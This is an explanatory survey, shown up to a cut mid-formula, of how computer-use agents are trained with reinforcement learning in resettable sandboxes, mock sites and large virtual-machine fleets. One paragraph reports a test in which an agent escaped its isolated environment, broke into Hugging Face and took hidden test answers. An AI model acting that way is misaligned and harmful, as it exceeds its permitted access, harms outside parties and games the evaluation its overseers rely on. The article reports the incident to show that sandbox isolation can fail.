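# Computer-use agents trained in sandboxes: large-scale online reinforcement learning and the difficulty of defining goals

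## What a computer-use agent is and how reinforcement learning trains it

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software the way a person does. It receives an image of the screen and responds with mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. Programs have long controlled other programs through application programming interfaces (APIs), the sets of commands that one piece of software offers to another. But much software has no API, or has one that covers only some of its functions, and an agent that works through the screen can in principle use anything a person can. Companies now sell these agents for clerical work. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model of the same name, mentions online forms, customer records, calendars and email drafts, and reports that the model took roughly 40 minutes on a long test workflow.

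Developers train such a model in two ways. The first is to have it imitate recordings of computer use. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks on disposable computers, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

### One step of the loop

The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), by the NorthCUA team at a Shanghai company, describes a small task in the email program Thunderbird. The user wants Thunderbird switched to its Tags view, the Get Messages button hidden, and the program then closed so that it saves the settings.

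Suppose the agent has already reached Tags view. The model receives the instruction, the history of the attempt and a new screenshot. It writes some brief reasoning that the button is in the header of the folder pane, which has its own menu. Then it writes one action, a left click at the coordinates of that menu. A separate program performs the click, waits for the screen to stop changing and takes another screenshot, which shows the open menu with an entry called Show Get Messages. The model receives this screenshot at the start of the next step.

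The model acts on the machine only through other software. *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, describes a setup in which the model issues requests and the customer's application carries them out and returns the results. A request to click must include a position. NorthCUA expresses every position on a scale from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, so the same coordinates refer to the same relative position on any screen. For example, a control at pixel (960, 270) of a 1920 × 1080 display becomes (500, 250).

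Action sets differ little between developers. The one below comes from the Qwen Team and XLang Lab's *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which describes an agent that receives only screenshots and has no access to a web page's code or a command line.

| Kind | Actions |
|---|---|
| Keyboard | press a key or key combination; hold or release a key; type text |
| Mouse | move; left, right or middle click; double or triple click; drag; press or release the left button; scroll vertically or horizontally |
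| Control | request a new screenshot; wait for the interface to update; terminate with a status of success or failure; call the user for information or confirmation |

Much of the difficulty lies in the control actions. Waiting is needed because a screenshot can show a half-loaded page. To terminate, the agent must decide for itself that the work is finished, and stopping too early ruins an otherwise good attempt. Some interfaces have no explicit stop action. In OpenAI's *Computer use* documentation, the loop ends when the model returns no further computer action. Calling the user matters most before steps that are hard to undo. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), written for an early agent that worked in a web browser, describes training the model to ask before it sends an email or completes a purchase.

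Computer-use agents differ in how many actions they can take per turn, which makes their turn counts hard to compare. The Qwen-CUA agent issues one action per turn, while Claude can return several together, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot request. The application must run these in order and stop at the first failure, because text typed after a missed click would land in the wrong place. On the same long workflows, *Qwen-CUA* reports 219 turns per task for its own agent and 84 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but notes that part of the difference comes from how actions are grouped into turns.

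The other is memory, because screenshots take up a lot of a model's limited input. The Qwen-CUA agent keeps at most 20 screenshots in its input and replaces older ones with a text placeholder, but keeps its earlier reasoning and actions.

### Environment, rollout, policy and reward

In reinforcement learning, the *environment* is everything the agent acts on during a task: the computer, its applications, files and accounts. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at the task, from the starting state until the agent stops or reaches a step limit. *Qwen-CUA* sets this limit at 100 turns in training. The *trajectory* is the record of the screenshots, reasoning and actions in that attempt. A task consists of an instruction, a reproducible starting state and a rule for scoring the result.

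The *policy* is the model itself, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey of the field, write it as $\pi(a_t \mid \mathcal{H}_t)$, the probability of action $a_t$ at step $t$ given the history

$$\mathcal{H}_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t),$$

where each $o$ is an observation, usually a screenshot. The whole history has to go in because a screenshot shows only part of the environment's true state. Thunderbird can display the right view before it has written the setting to disk, and nothing on the screen gives that away.

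The *reward* is the number that the scoring rule returns. In the simplest and commonest arrangement it is 0 at every step except the last, where it is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training tries to raise the expected total,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $H$ is the step limit and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With a single pass-or-fail reward and no discount ($\gamma = 1$), this reduces to the probability that the agent completes the task.

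How predictably a computer responds to an agent's actions depends on the environment. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) treats a simulated computer as mostly deterministic, so that the same click in the same state has the same effect. Hu and colleagues say the effects of actions are often random, because of network delays and pages that load piece by piece. The first description is reasonable for a sealed machine and the second for the live web. Even on a perfectly predictable machine, attempts at the same task will differ because the policy samples its actions from a probability distribution.

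In the NorthCUA example, two attempts shared their first five actions and reached Tags view. In the first attempt, the agent then switched off the entire header of the folder pane, which removed Get Messages and every other control there. In the second, it opened the header's menu and unticked Show Get Messages. Both times, the agent closed Thunderbird and reported that the task was complete. A program then inspected the saved settings and returned 0 for the first attempt and 1 for the second.

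### Demonstrations first, then practice

Imitation does not require this scoring during training. Developers collect trajectories in which a paid annotator or a stronger AI model completed a task, then train the model to predict the demonstrator's next action at each step. People seldom write down the reasons for their clicks, so the Qwen team had a model reconstruct the reasoning behind each recorded human action and then filtered out the reconstructions that did not fit.

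Imitation works well for the basics, but its gains are limited. In *COMPUTERRL*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that human annotation of complex tasks takes too much labour to scale, and that a model trained to copy another is limited by that model's ability. They add that agents trained either way tend to recover poorly from errors.

A competent demonstrator rarely opens the wrong menu, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do once the wrong menu is open. An imitator that slips lands on a screen unlike those it trained on, where its next choice is worse, and the errors compound. Suppose it slips on 1 percent of steps and, in the worst case, never recovers. It then spends an average of 37 steps off course in a 100-step task and 114 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length roughly triples the number of steps off course. Hu and colleagues give the general result, which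 goes back to work by Ross and others in 2011. With an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step over a task of $H$ steps, the worst-case loss in performance grows with $\epsilon H^2$ rather than $\epsilon H$.

Online reinforcement learning addresses the problem directly. "Online" means that the model trains on fresh rollouts made by its current or a very recent version, so it visits the screens that its own mistakes lead to. A rollout that recovers from opening the wrong menu and completes the task earns the full reward. *Qwen-CUA* checks the final state of the machine and does not compare the actions with a reference sequence, so the agent can find a shorter path than any demonstrator took. The model also learns what to avoid from failed rollouts.

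Training starts with imitation because a model that cannot reliably hit a button will almost never finish a twenty-step task by accident. If every rollout scores 0, the scores provide no basis for preferring one action over another. Lai and colleagues call their imitation stage a cold start for this reason, and they built it from more than 180,000 correct steps. OpenAI described the same division for Operator, with supervised learning teaching the model to read screens and control the mouse and keyboard, and reinforcement learning adding reasoning, error correction and the ability to adapt to unexpected events.

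*NorthCUA Technical Report* describes training an agent first on over four million recorded interface steps, then on about 310,000 steps from long, carefully checked demonstrations, and finally with reinforcement learning on roughly 2,000 tasks. Reinforcement learning added 2 to 3 percentage points of success on short desktop tasks, while the stage before it added 7 to 15. Lai and colleagues, whose agent started from a far lower level, report a relative gain of 66 percent from reinforcement learning. So the benefit of reinforcement learning depends a good deal on how much the agent has already learned from demonstrations.

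In practice, the two methods overlap more than the theory suggests. Demonstration sets can include recoveries from errors, and NorthCUA deliberately keeps trajectories that contain an error, its correction and a verified finish. But demonstrations collected in advance cannot include the particular mistakes that the new model will make. Developers also return to imitation after reinforcement learning has begun. Lai and colleagues alternate the two, retraining the model on its own successful rollouts when progress stalls. The Qwen team collects new human demonstrations between training runs, especially for professional software such as computer-aided design tools, where an agent is unlikely to find the right procedure by trial and error.

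### What one attempt costs

In reinforcement learning on math problems, each attempt needs only a model to write a solution and a program to compare its final answer with the known one. A computer-use attempt, or rollout, needs a running computer with the right applications and files throughout. Its steps also have to happen in order, because the model must see the result of one click before choosing the next.

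Hu and colleagues put the time for each of those interface steps at 0.5 to 2 seconds, compared with microseconds for a move in a simulated game, and they regard this delay as the main obstacle to scaling. Some of the delay is built into the training software. *cua-speedrun* (2026) timed two widely used training environments and found that both pause for two seconds after every action. In one of them, Gym-Anything, a click took about 2.8 seconds from command to new screenshot, including 2.1 seconds of fixed waits. A better way of detecting that the screen has settled would remove much of this delay, although the model would still need time to read each screenshot and write its reasoning.

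*CUA-Universe* (2026) reports that a rollout, meaning one whole attempt at a task, takes five minutes on average, including the time to reset the machine, call the model, carry out the actions and wait for the screen to settle. The main training run in *Qwen-CUA*, one of the largest, made 1,000 updates to the model, each using up to 2,048 rollouts, or up to about two million in total. At five minutes each, a single computer would need nearly twenty years to complete that many. *CUA-Gym* (2026) attributes most of the cost of its training runs to rollouts, and reports that the expensive processors that update the model are comparatively idle until rollouts finish.

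Each attempt provides little feedback for training. On short desktop tasks, the Qwen-CUA agent takes about 14 steps and writes some 3,600 tokens (word fragments) per attempt. On long workflows, it writes around 245,000. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. The score also doesn't show which steps led to it. The failed Thunderbird attempt got a 0 even though its first five actions were the same as those of the successful one. Some scoring rules reduce this problem by giving partial credit for parts of a task. *PRO-CUA* (2026) has a second model grade individual steps, which provides far more feedback per attempt if the grades are right.

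Real accounts are also unsuitable for this practice. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran Operator on 100 prompts resembling everyday requests and found 13 errors. Five were hard to reverse or possibly severe, such as sending an email to the wrong recipient. A model making millions of attempts during training would make such errors constantly. It needs a *sandbox*, an environment where its actions affect nothing outside and which its operators can reset to the starting state.

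Training computer-use agents at scale therefore poses two problems. The first is supplying enough practice, which is largely a matter of engineering and money. The second is telling whether an attempt did what the user wanted, which more computers do not solve. In the failed Thunderbird attempt, the Get Messages button did disappear, as the user had asked. The attempt scored 0 only because somebody judged, surely correctly, that the user wanted to keep the other controls, and wrote that requirement into the check.

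## Giving each attempt its own resettable computer

The NorthCUA team could compare its two Thunderbird attempts only because both began in the same state, with the Get Messages button still in place. If the first attempt's damage had carried over, the second would have started with a folder pane that had no header and no menu to click. A training sandbox has to reset exactly, keep simultaneous attempts from accessing each other's files, and let a program inspect what each attempt left behind.

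### From snapshot to reset

Much of the later work on desktop agents reuses the environment that Xie, Zhang and colleagues built for *OSWorld* (2024). It has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, with real programs such as Chrome, Thunderbird and the LibreOffice office suite. Each task comes with a configuration file, which a coordinating program follows through the life of one sandbox:

1. The program creates a virtual computer from a snapshot, which is a saved copy of a computer's complete state at one moment.
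2. It runs set-up commands that download the task's files, open applications and arrange windows.
3. The agent works until it declares the task finished or impossible, or reaches the step limit.
4. The program prepares the result for inspection, for example by saving a file or reopening an application.
5. It copies the relevant files and settings out of the virtual computer and runs the task's checking script on them.
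6. It restores the snapshot for the next attempt.

The set-up commands are used partly to save space, since a separate snapshot for each task would take gigabytes, most of it identical from one task to the next. They also let a task begin midway through work, with several programs already open, which is when people tend to want help. *OS-MAP* (2025), a later benchmark, combines snapshots with set-up commands. Its developers set up complicated starting points by hand, such as a chat server that already has users and messages, and save each one as a snapshot. A short script then adds the details of each task.

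Step 5 takes the most work to build, because desktop programs store their settings for their own use. Thunderbird, for instance, encrypts account information, and Xie and colleagues needed reverse-engineering tools to read it. They wrote 134 different checking functions. Step 4 can also affect the score, because if the program saves a document before checking it, an agent that did not save may still pass.

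Returning to the middle of a task requires restoring memory as well as the disk, because open windows and unsaved text exist only in memory. *OS-Wizard* (2026) describes a checkpoint that saves both. The virtual machine starts from a base disk image that never changes and writes all changes to a separate overlay file. To save a checkpoint, the software pauses the machine, copies its memory to a second file and keeps the overlay. Loading the two files restores the desktop with the same windows open. The developers could not reliably restore the state of the simulated graphics card, so they ran the machines without one. This kept the screen contents in ordinary memory, which the checkpoint saves.

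A full checkpoint lets researchers try several actions from exactly the same screen. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* describes doing this to find out what each candidate click would actually do. The method failed on a few tasks that used the internet, where Google's search results could change between trials.

Tasks that don't need the computer's full state restored can use a simpler reset. *MCPWorld* (2025) treats full snapshots as too large and too slow to restore for frequent resets, so it backs up only the user data that an application has saved. This is quicker, but it can't restore unsaved edits or an open dialog box.

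### A virtual machine inside a container

OSWorld uses a *virtual machine*, a complete simulated computer with its own operating system. The main alternative is a *container*, an isolated set of processes that shares the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. A container starts faster and uses less memory because it doesn't boot a second operating system. But a container on a Linux server can't run Windows, and a flaw in the shared kernel can expose the host. Containers suit web servers and command-line programs, but a full desktop usually needs a virtual machine. Virtual machine software can also save and restore the contents of the machine's memory.

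When Lai and colleagues ran many OSWorld virtual machines at once, the machines overloaded the processors, froze and lost their network addresses. To fix this, they ran each virtual machine inside a Docker container and trimmed the disk image.

The virtual machine runs inside a container because the two layers do different jobs. The virtual machine provides the desktop and the snapshots. The container packages the software that runs the virtual machine, so any server in a cluster can start one with a standard command and limit its memory use. In *OS-Wizard*, the container starts the virtual machine and connects it to two folders on the server, one for the disk images and one for a control channel through which an outside program can pause the machine.

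Yan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Sandbox*, question whether every attempt needs its own computer. Two attempts at a shopping task need separate carts, orders and logins, but they can use the same shop program. Their system keeps one copy of the program running and gives each attempt a private set of data. Each set starts out sharing everything with the original and stores only what the attempt changes, a technique called copy-on-write. For a 3.6-gigabyte shop database, this cut the time to create a private copy from 5.5 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

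Attempts can get mixed up. In a stress test, Yan and colleagues switched an attempt to fresh data while some of its earlier requests were still running, and old and new data mixed in all 100 trials. When the system waited for those requests to finish first, they never mixed. The method also requires someone to list every database, file, cache and session that an application can change, because anything missing from the list could leak from one attempt into another.

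Agents scored higher on this shared system than on ordinary Docker environments in all twelve comparisons that Yan and colleagues ran. They present this as evidence that sharing does no harm, but equivalent systems would have produced about the same scores. One model's success rate on OSWorld rose from 24.4 percent on Docker to 34.4 percent on the shared system. A gap that large suggests that the infrastructure itself affects which attempts succeed, perhaps through its speed or reliability.

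Isolation can also fail outright. Scientific American reported on a 2026 test in which OpenAI measured how well its models could exploit software flaws, with the usual safeguards loosened. An agent escaped its supposedly isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the test's hidden answers. An agent practising on spreadsheets isn't told to look for such flaws, but the incident shows that the software isolating a sandbox can have them.

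### Why practice moved off live websites

Restoring a snapshot can reset the browser, but it can't cancel an airline ticket the agent bought or recall a message the agent sent.

Microsoft's *Echoverse*, a July 2026 account of twelve practice environments, gives further reasons to avoid live sites. Most of the work people want to hand over, such as email, banking and health records, requires a login. The company keeps the state of each account in its own database, which outsiders can't read, so a checker has only what appears on the screen. Public pages need no login, but they get redesigned, their listings change and the dates on them pass. Training repeats each task many times and needs the page to be the same each time.

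Many sites also slow down or block automated visitors, or show them a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. Microsoft reports that on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live sites, one model succeeded 66.5 percent of the time with a hosted browser service that avoids most of the blocks, and 50.9 percent without it. In training, a blocked attempt would score 0 however well the agent had done.

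OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) was a collection of a thousand games and browser tasks that an agent operated through screen pixels, keyboard and mouse. Each environment ran in a Docker container with two connections to the outside, one for the picture and the agent's key presses and the other for the reward. For many games the reward was the score on the screen, which a small neural network read from the image. Only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games in the release had a working reward. For a browser task that required searching for a particular flight, OpenAI used recordings of airline sites so that agents would not book lots of real flights.

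In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) took the same approach further. They recorded the traffic between a browser and a website and used it to build an offline copy that behaved the same way every time. They called the copy an approximation, and a recording can't supply pages that nobody visited while it was being made.

OpenAI found that on some browser tasks, agents trained by reinforcement learning rarely succeeded by chance, though they could learn those tasks by imitating people. It later replaced Universe with a library called Retro, but the idea survived. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, a developer of ChatGPT agent said that the team's codename for the agent's computer-use part was "World of Bits 2".

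The modern replacement for a live site is a *mock site*, a working imitation with its own database. Microsoft's EchoStay imitates a holiday-rental site, with about 87 page addresses, 23 database tables, and listings and reviews from a public collection of Airbnb data. When an agent books a room, the site records the booking in the database, where a checker can find it by comparing the data before and after. To reset the site, the software restores the database. The site's date is also fixed, so a search for a weekend in March returns the same rooms on every attempt.

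A mock site can have faults that look like failures by the agent. On EchoStay, a broken control for choosing the number of guests made some bookings impossible. Repairing it raised the share of those bookings that could be completed from 48 to 78 percent. On a mock discussion forum, the number of tasks solved in one set of 37 rose from 0 to 36 after Microsoft fixed the interface and made the pages load faster. An agent trained on the earlier versions would have been marked down for correct behaviour.

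### What each kind of environment keeps and loses

Developers now choose among several kinds of environment, mainly by deciding how much real software to give up for more control.

| Environment | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop software in a virtual machine | real applications with their quirks; full snapshots | light running costs; easy access to stored settings |
| Private copy of real web software | real server code and a readable database | any product whose code is not available |
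| Mock site | control over data, dates and resets | any behaviour that its builders left out |
| Phone emulator | the Android system, real apps, pop-ups and permission requests | the physical phone; live accounts, unless developers connect them |
| Physical Mac | macOS and its applications | cheap copying on ordinary servers |
| Computer imitated by generated code | linked sites, files and a personal history, at low cost | the detailed behaviour of real products |
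| Learned world model | predicted screens with no software to install | a true state for a checker to inspect |

A phone emulator imitates a phone's hardware so that Android and its apps can run on a server. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (*MAI-UI Technical Report*, 2025) trained phone agents for Alibaba in up to 512 environments at once. They wanted live environments because agents trained only on recordings get used to particular layouts, while real apps change between versions and permission requests can appear at any moment.

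Software licences also affect how easily these computers can be copied. OSWorld's main tasks use Ubuntu and mostly free software, which anyone may copy, but its 43 Windows tasks require users to activate the software themselves.

Apple's licence for macOS Sequoia, released in 2024, is stricter. It allows the system to run only on Apple computers, and each Mac may run at most two additional copies in virtual machines, for purposes such as software development and testing. Running 48 virtual copies of macOS would therefore take 24 Macs, while a single server with 192 processor cores could run 48 Ubuntu desktops at four cores each.

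In August 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI was buying tens of thousands of Mac minis and Mac Studios and using Macs to train agents with reinforcement learning. NDTV Profit, which relayed the report, noted that neither OpenAI nor Apple had confirmed the number. The Information also reported that Anthropic was renting Mac mini capacity through Amazon's cloud service. NDTV Profit explained that having so many machines would let OpenAI run many attempts at once. The licence may be another reason to buy many small machines.

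### Imitating a whole computer

A mock site imitates one product, but tasks tend to involve several. Someone ordering a part might find the approval in a chat, the specification in a PDF and the part itself in an online shop. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research and several universities, generated whole personal computers with this kind of connected material.

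The system first invents a person with an occupation, named contacts, favourite websites and plans that run over several days. A coding model then takes the days one at a time, writing a program for each that adds that day's messages, orders and files to the computer's databases and folders. The system keeps the result only if running the program twice produces exactly the same state, so training can return to any day as a starting point.

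The process produced 640 starting states for about 36 invented people. By the last day, a computer held an average of about 170,000 database records and 50 local files, yet took up only 59 megabytes. The websites come from a set of 15 imitations of real sites, with pictures. An agent can click through these sites, run commands, or directly call services such as chat. An earlier system, *Agent World Model*, had 1,000 generated environments, but each was a single application that the agent used through text.

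In one task, an audio-visual technician needs a surge protector for an equipment rack. The agent finds the customer's approval in a chat, compares three files and ranks the possible products. Two products in the shop have identical listed specifications, so the agent must look at the photographs to find the one with a white body and a digital display. It then adds that one to the cart, writes a restocking note and messages a colleague. The whole task takes place in files and databases that a program can check.

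Wang and colleagues kept 341 such tasks after automatic quality checks. GPT-6 Astra solved about 60 percent of a held-out sample on the first try and failed 27 percent even with eight tries.

They then trained two Qwen models entirely on these computers and tested them on eight outside benchmarks, leaving out live sites that blocked the agents with CAPTCHAs or other restrictions. The larger model's average score rose from 42.8 to 53.4 and the smaller one's from 21.8 to 30.0. Both improved on every benchmark, though the smaller model rose only from 0.9 to 1.0 on OSWorld 2.0, a set of long tasks.

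Some of these gains came from imitating 100 attempts by GLM-5.2, a stronger model, before reinforcement learning began. Without this step, the larger model's average improved about half as much, to 48.1. None of the training methods clearly helped on the hardest quarter of the outside tasks. The agents could also run commands and call services, so the results are weaker evidence about agents that have only a screen and a mouse.

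A more radical approach replaces the software with a *learned world model*, an AI model that predicts what will happen after an action. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) describes one for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. It predicts the next screen from the current screen and an action, so an agent can see the likely effect of deleting something before deleting it.

This is appealing for planning but unreliable for long practice. Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, warn that language models used this way invent results, and that the errors can build up across steps. A predicted screen also has no saved file or database behind it, so a checker could judge only the picture and might reward an agent for a spreadsheet that was never saved. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model When Conditioned on Tutorials* found little gain from such predictions once agents had written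 instructions. That result concerns choosing actions during a task and doesn't settle whether predicted screens could be useful in training.

### How faithful the imitation has to be

Generated worlds are easy to copy, reset and check because their builders control the database, but they contain only the behaviour somebody thought to put in. A real shop might release a reserved item after ten minutes, or hold an order because of something the customer did last month. Yan and colleagues argue that simulations leave out this sort of hidden state, along with an action's side effects in other systems. *CUA-Universe* similarly argues that generated web pages leave a gap between practice and actual software. The gap is real, though both papers have a stake in the argument because they offer ways to train on real applications.

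Microsoft accepts part of the criticism but argues that a realistic appearance matters less than whether actions have the right consequences. If an agent sends a message, it should appear in the recipient's account, and a cancelled meeting should disappear from both calendars.

To test this, Microsoft trained one model on a shallow imitation of a website, with short, self-contained tasks, and another on a deep one, where early actions affected later choices. It then ran both on the live site. On the recipe site Allrecipes, shallow practice lowered the success rate from 80 to 75 percent, while deep practice raised it to 85. On Hugging Face's site, shallow practice left the rate at 48 percent, while deep practice raised it to 65. The tests were small, and the gain on Hugging Face's 37 tasks amounts to about six more completed. But the results suggest that training on a poor imitation can be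 worse than not training on one at all, which is close to what the critics say.

The gap between the practice worlds and real sites is harder to measure. Training on all twelve of Microsoft's worlds raised a model's average score in those worlds from 36.5 to 67.1 percent, but added 5 points on WebVoyager and 3 on Online-Mind2Web, two benchmarks that use live sites. Microsoft attributes the difference to subject matter, since the live benchmarks mostly involve looking things up on public sites and the mock sites mostly involve making changes behind a login. There is some support for this, as adding a mock code-hosting site to the training raised the score on the live GitHub site from 58.5 to 63.4 percent.

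More practice in the same environments did not close the gap. When the number of recorded attempts grew from 6,400 to 20,000, the WebVoyager score rose only from 54.8 to 55.6 percent, and the Online-Mind2Web score fell from 40.1 to 37.2 percent. Adding new kinds of environments helped more. This suggests that variety is the most useful thing generated environments can supply, provided each one is deep enough to be worth practising in.

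None of these experiments directly compares training on real software with training on a generated copy. Microsoft compared one imitation with another, and Yan and colleagues compared two ways of running the same software. A fair test would train the same agent both ways on the same budget, then try the two resulting agents in real mailboxes and bank accounts, where fidelity matters most and a failed attempt can't be reset.

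## Running thousands of computers at once

Running many practice desktops at once takes a lot of hardware. *MintAct* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of small agents that Apple trained on phones, desktops and websites. Each virtual desktop had 10 processor cores and 40 gigabytes of memory, and more than 200 ran at once, which takes over 2,000 cores and 8 terabytes of memory. Two thousand such desktops would need 20,000 cores and 80 terabytes.

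Qin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used much less hardware in *OSGym*, fitting 128 desktops on one server with 88 cores and 768 gigabytes of memory, or about 0.7 cores and 6 gigabytes each. At that density, 2,000 desktops need 16 servers, with about 1,400 cores and 12 terabytes of memory in total. Both groups started from OSWorld's desktops, so the gap probably reflects how much hardware they set aside more than what the software needs. Yan and colleagues found that ordinary OSWorld desktops each used less than 3 gigabytes while working.

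A desktop with too little processor time reserved for it responds late, and the agent may then act on a screenshot of a half-loaded page.

### Fitting more desktops on a server

A desktop needs processor time in bursts. It uses a lot while an application opens or a page loads, then almost none while the model processes the screenshot and generates its next action. A small server running a single desktop must be large enough for the bursts, and its cores are idle the rest of the time. On a large server, desktops can share the same cores because their bursts mostly happen at different times.

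Suppose each desktop needs four cores a tenth of the time and none otherwise. On separate servers, 128 desktops need 512 cores. On one shared server, about 13 are busy at any moment and use about 51 cores. If the bursts are independent, demand will exceed 92 cores well under 1 percent of the time. But if the training software resets every desktop at once, all 128 start up together and the bursts are no longer independent.

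Memory is harder to share in this way, because an open application keeps its memory while it sits idle. Qin and colleagues found that processors set the limit when few desktops share a server, and memory when many do. Memory was also the cheaper part. At 2025 prices, they put 32 gigabytes at 10 to 20 percent of the cost of a 16-core processor. They therefore looked for servers with a lot of memory, and compared three kinds:

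| Server | Desktops it holds | Cost per desktop per day |
|---|---|---|
| 96 cores, 192 GB | 36 | $2.10 |
| 96 cores, 768 GB | 128 | $0.78 |
| 88 cores of a cheaper type, 768 GB | 128 | $0.23 |

Quadrupling the memory raised the number of desktops from 36 to 128 without adding cores, and cut the cost per desktop by 63 percent. The further drop from 78 to 23 cents comes from renting a cheaper machine, since both servers hold 128 desktops. The overall saving of about 90 percent is therefore due partly to fitting more desktops on each server and partly to cheaper hardware.

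### Disk copies and start-up

Each of these desktops starts from a disk image of about 24 gigabytes. Full copies for 128 desktops take up 3.1 terabytes, and each copy takes 30 seconds to make. Qin and colleagues instead used copy-on-write in the file system, which cut the disk space by 88 percent, to 366 gigabytes, and the time per copy to 0.8 seconds. Making 128 copies one after another would take under two minutes instead of more than an hour.

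Heavy use gradually slows the file system down. To counter this, an optional timer reboots idle servers every 48 hours.

Even with a quick disk copy, a virtual machine takes time to start. The system therefore creates all 128 machines on a server before training begins. After each task, it resets the machine and returns it to a pool for the next one. Before adding a machine, it checks that at least 10 percent of the server's memory and 8 gigabytes are free, after subtracting the memory that machines still starting up will need. Without that subtraction, several machines starting together could each pass the check and then use up the server's memory.

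Linux also limits how many files, network connections and similar resources a server can have open, and the defaults are far too low for 128 virtual machines. Virtual machines that hit these limits can fail without an error message. Qin and colleagues raised one limit, on the number of programs watching for file changes, from 128 to 8,192.

Phone emulators have the same start-up problem. Zhou and colleagues ran 512 of them on ten cloud servers. A central program, the Environment Manager, assigns emulators to attempts through a single interface, whichever server they are on. When an attempt ends, the manager resets the emulator's container and reuses it. If a container fails, the manager replaces it with one from a standby pool.

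Increasing the number of emulators from 32 to 512 improved the trained agent's score by 5.2 points. The larger number allows up to 16 times as many attempts in the same period, so the agent may simply have benefited from more practice.

Reuse also avoids repeating set-up, which often fails. When the Qwen team tested its agent on Gym-Anything, a large collection of separately packaged applications, 71 Linux environments were unavailable because their set-up was incomplete or had failed. According to *Qwen-CUA*, the most common cause was a service that did not respond in time after starting (18 cases). Set-up scripts that ended in an error accounted for another 12, and conflicts with the container software for 9. The team later repaired 15 of the 71 environments.

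### Lost connections, frozen machines and stragglers

In a large fleet, something is nearly always broken. If each desktop failed once a day on average, a fleet of 2,000 would have a failure about every 43 seconds. The training software has to keep running when individual desktops fail.

Lai and colleagues put their virtual machines in containers to stop the freezes and lost network addresses. They also had to spread the machines over many servers, which OSWorld's own software could not do. They connected the servers with gRPC, a common system that lets programs on different computers call one another, and used a central program to allocate the machines. A web page shows the state of every desktop and agent, which helps with finding faults. They report running several thousand desktops at once but give no throughput, failure rate or cost in the main text, so it is hard to judge how much useful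 practice the desktops produced.

In the system that Qin and colleagues built, each desktop has its own state manager, a small program that resets, monitors and restarts that desktop alone. They argue that a single manager for thousands of desktops would become slow, and that its failure could halt the whole system. Recovery then happens in stages:

1. If an action fails because of a timeout or a lost connection, the software tries it again, up to ten times by default.
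2. If the machine stays broken, the software gives the task to another machine from the pool.
3. If a whole server stops responding to the health checks, which run every ten seconds, the software sends its work elsewhere.

In one test, every desktop had crashed at the start, and the system restored them all without help. The training program still reaches the desktops through a single, central data server. Zhou and colleagues also use a central manager, which evidently handles 512 emulators.

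Retrying an action can cause new errors. If a click on Send takes effect but the confirmation is lost, a second click may send the message again. The checker would then count a network fault as the agent's mistake.

The Qwen team needs 16 attempts per task for each update of the model. Because some attempts break down, it starts up to 20, discards the broken ones and keeps the first 16 valid ones. If 5 percent of attempts broke independently, 56 percent of groups would lose at least one attempt without spares. With four spares, only about 0.3 percent of groups would have fewer than 16 valid attempts.

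Slow attempts leave computers idle even when nothing is broken. Gao and colleagues note that the time per interface step varies a lot between phones, websites and desktops. If training waits for a whole batch, computers that finish early must wait for the slowest attempt. If most attempts take five minutes and the slowest takes twenty, most of the desktops sit idle three quarters of the time.

Spare attempts may also help here. If the "first 16" in the Qwen rule means the first to finish, the system does not have to wait for the slowest four, but it would then favour short attempts. Asynchronous training is the more general remedy. Desktops begin new attempts while the model is still learning from earlier ones. When an agent trains this way on several kinds of environment, the fastest kind supplies more and more of the data, so Gao and colleagues control the mix explicitly.

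### Sharing a running application

All of these systems give each attempt its own running software. Yan and colleagues instead let many attempts share one running application and separate only their data. They call each attempt's data a *state capsule*. It holds everything changeable that could affect what the agent sees later or how the checker scores the attempt.

The capsule uses copy-on-write over a read-only original for databases and the user's files. It gives each attempt a separate space for caches and search indexes, which the system can rebuild when that takes fewer resources than copying. Temporary items, such as the connection to a display, are not worth saving, so the system creates them again when the attempt becomes active.

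Yan and colleagues illustrate this with two attempts, A and B, at the same online shop. When A clicks "add to cart", the system first looks up A's database branch, login session and cache. The shared shop program then handles the click and writes the new item to A's branch. B's cart does not change, and A's checker reads only A's branch. To reset A, the system holds back new requests, waits for the current ones to finish and switches A to a clean branch. The shop program keeps running throughout, and B carries on shopping.

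For this to work, no two attempts may be able to write to the same data:

$$W_i^g \cap W_j^{g'} = \varnothing, \qquad i \neq j.$$

Here $W_i^g$ is the set of everything that attempt $i$ can write to in version $g$ of its capsule, where $g$ increases with each reset. The condition also applies across versions, so a delayed request from before a reset can't touch another attempt's data. Attempts can share read-only data, and most of the saving comes from sharing that data and the program itself.

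The condition holds only if the list of changeable data is complete. When the system cannot safely separate an item, it gives each attempt its own copy, which reduces the saving.

A simple model shows where the memory saving comes from. Let $m_P$ be the memory of the running application and $m_S$ the memory that each active attempt needs for itself. Leaving aside the capsules' own data, which both designs must hold, $N$ active attempts use

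$$M_{\text{separate}} = N(m_P + m_S), \qquad M_{\text{shared}} = m_P + N m_S + m_{\text{ctrl}},$$

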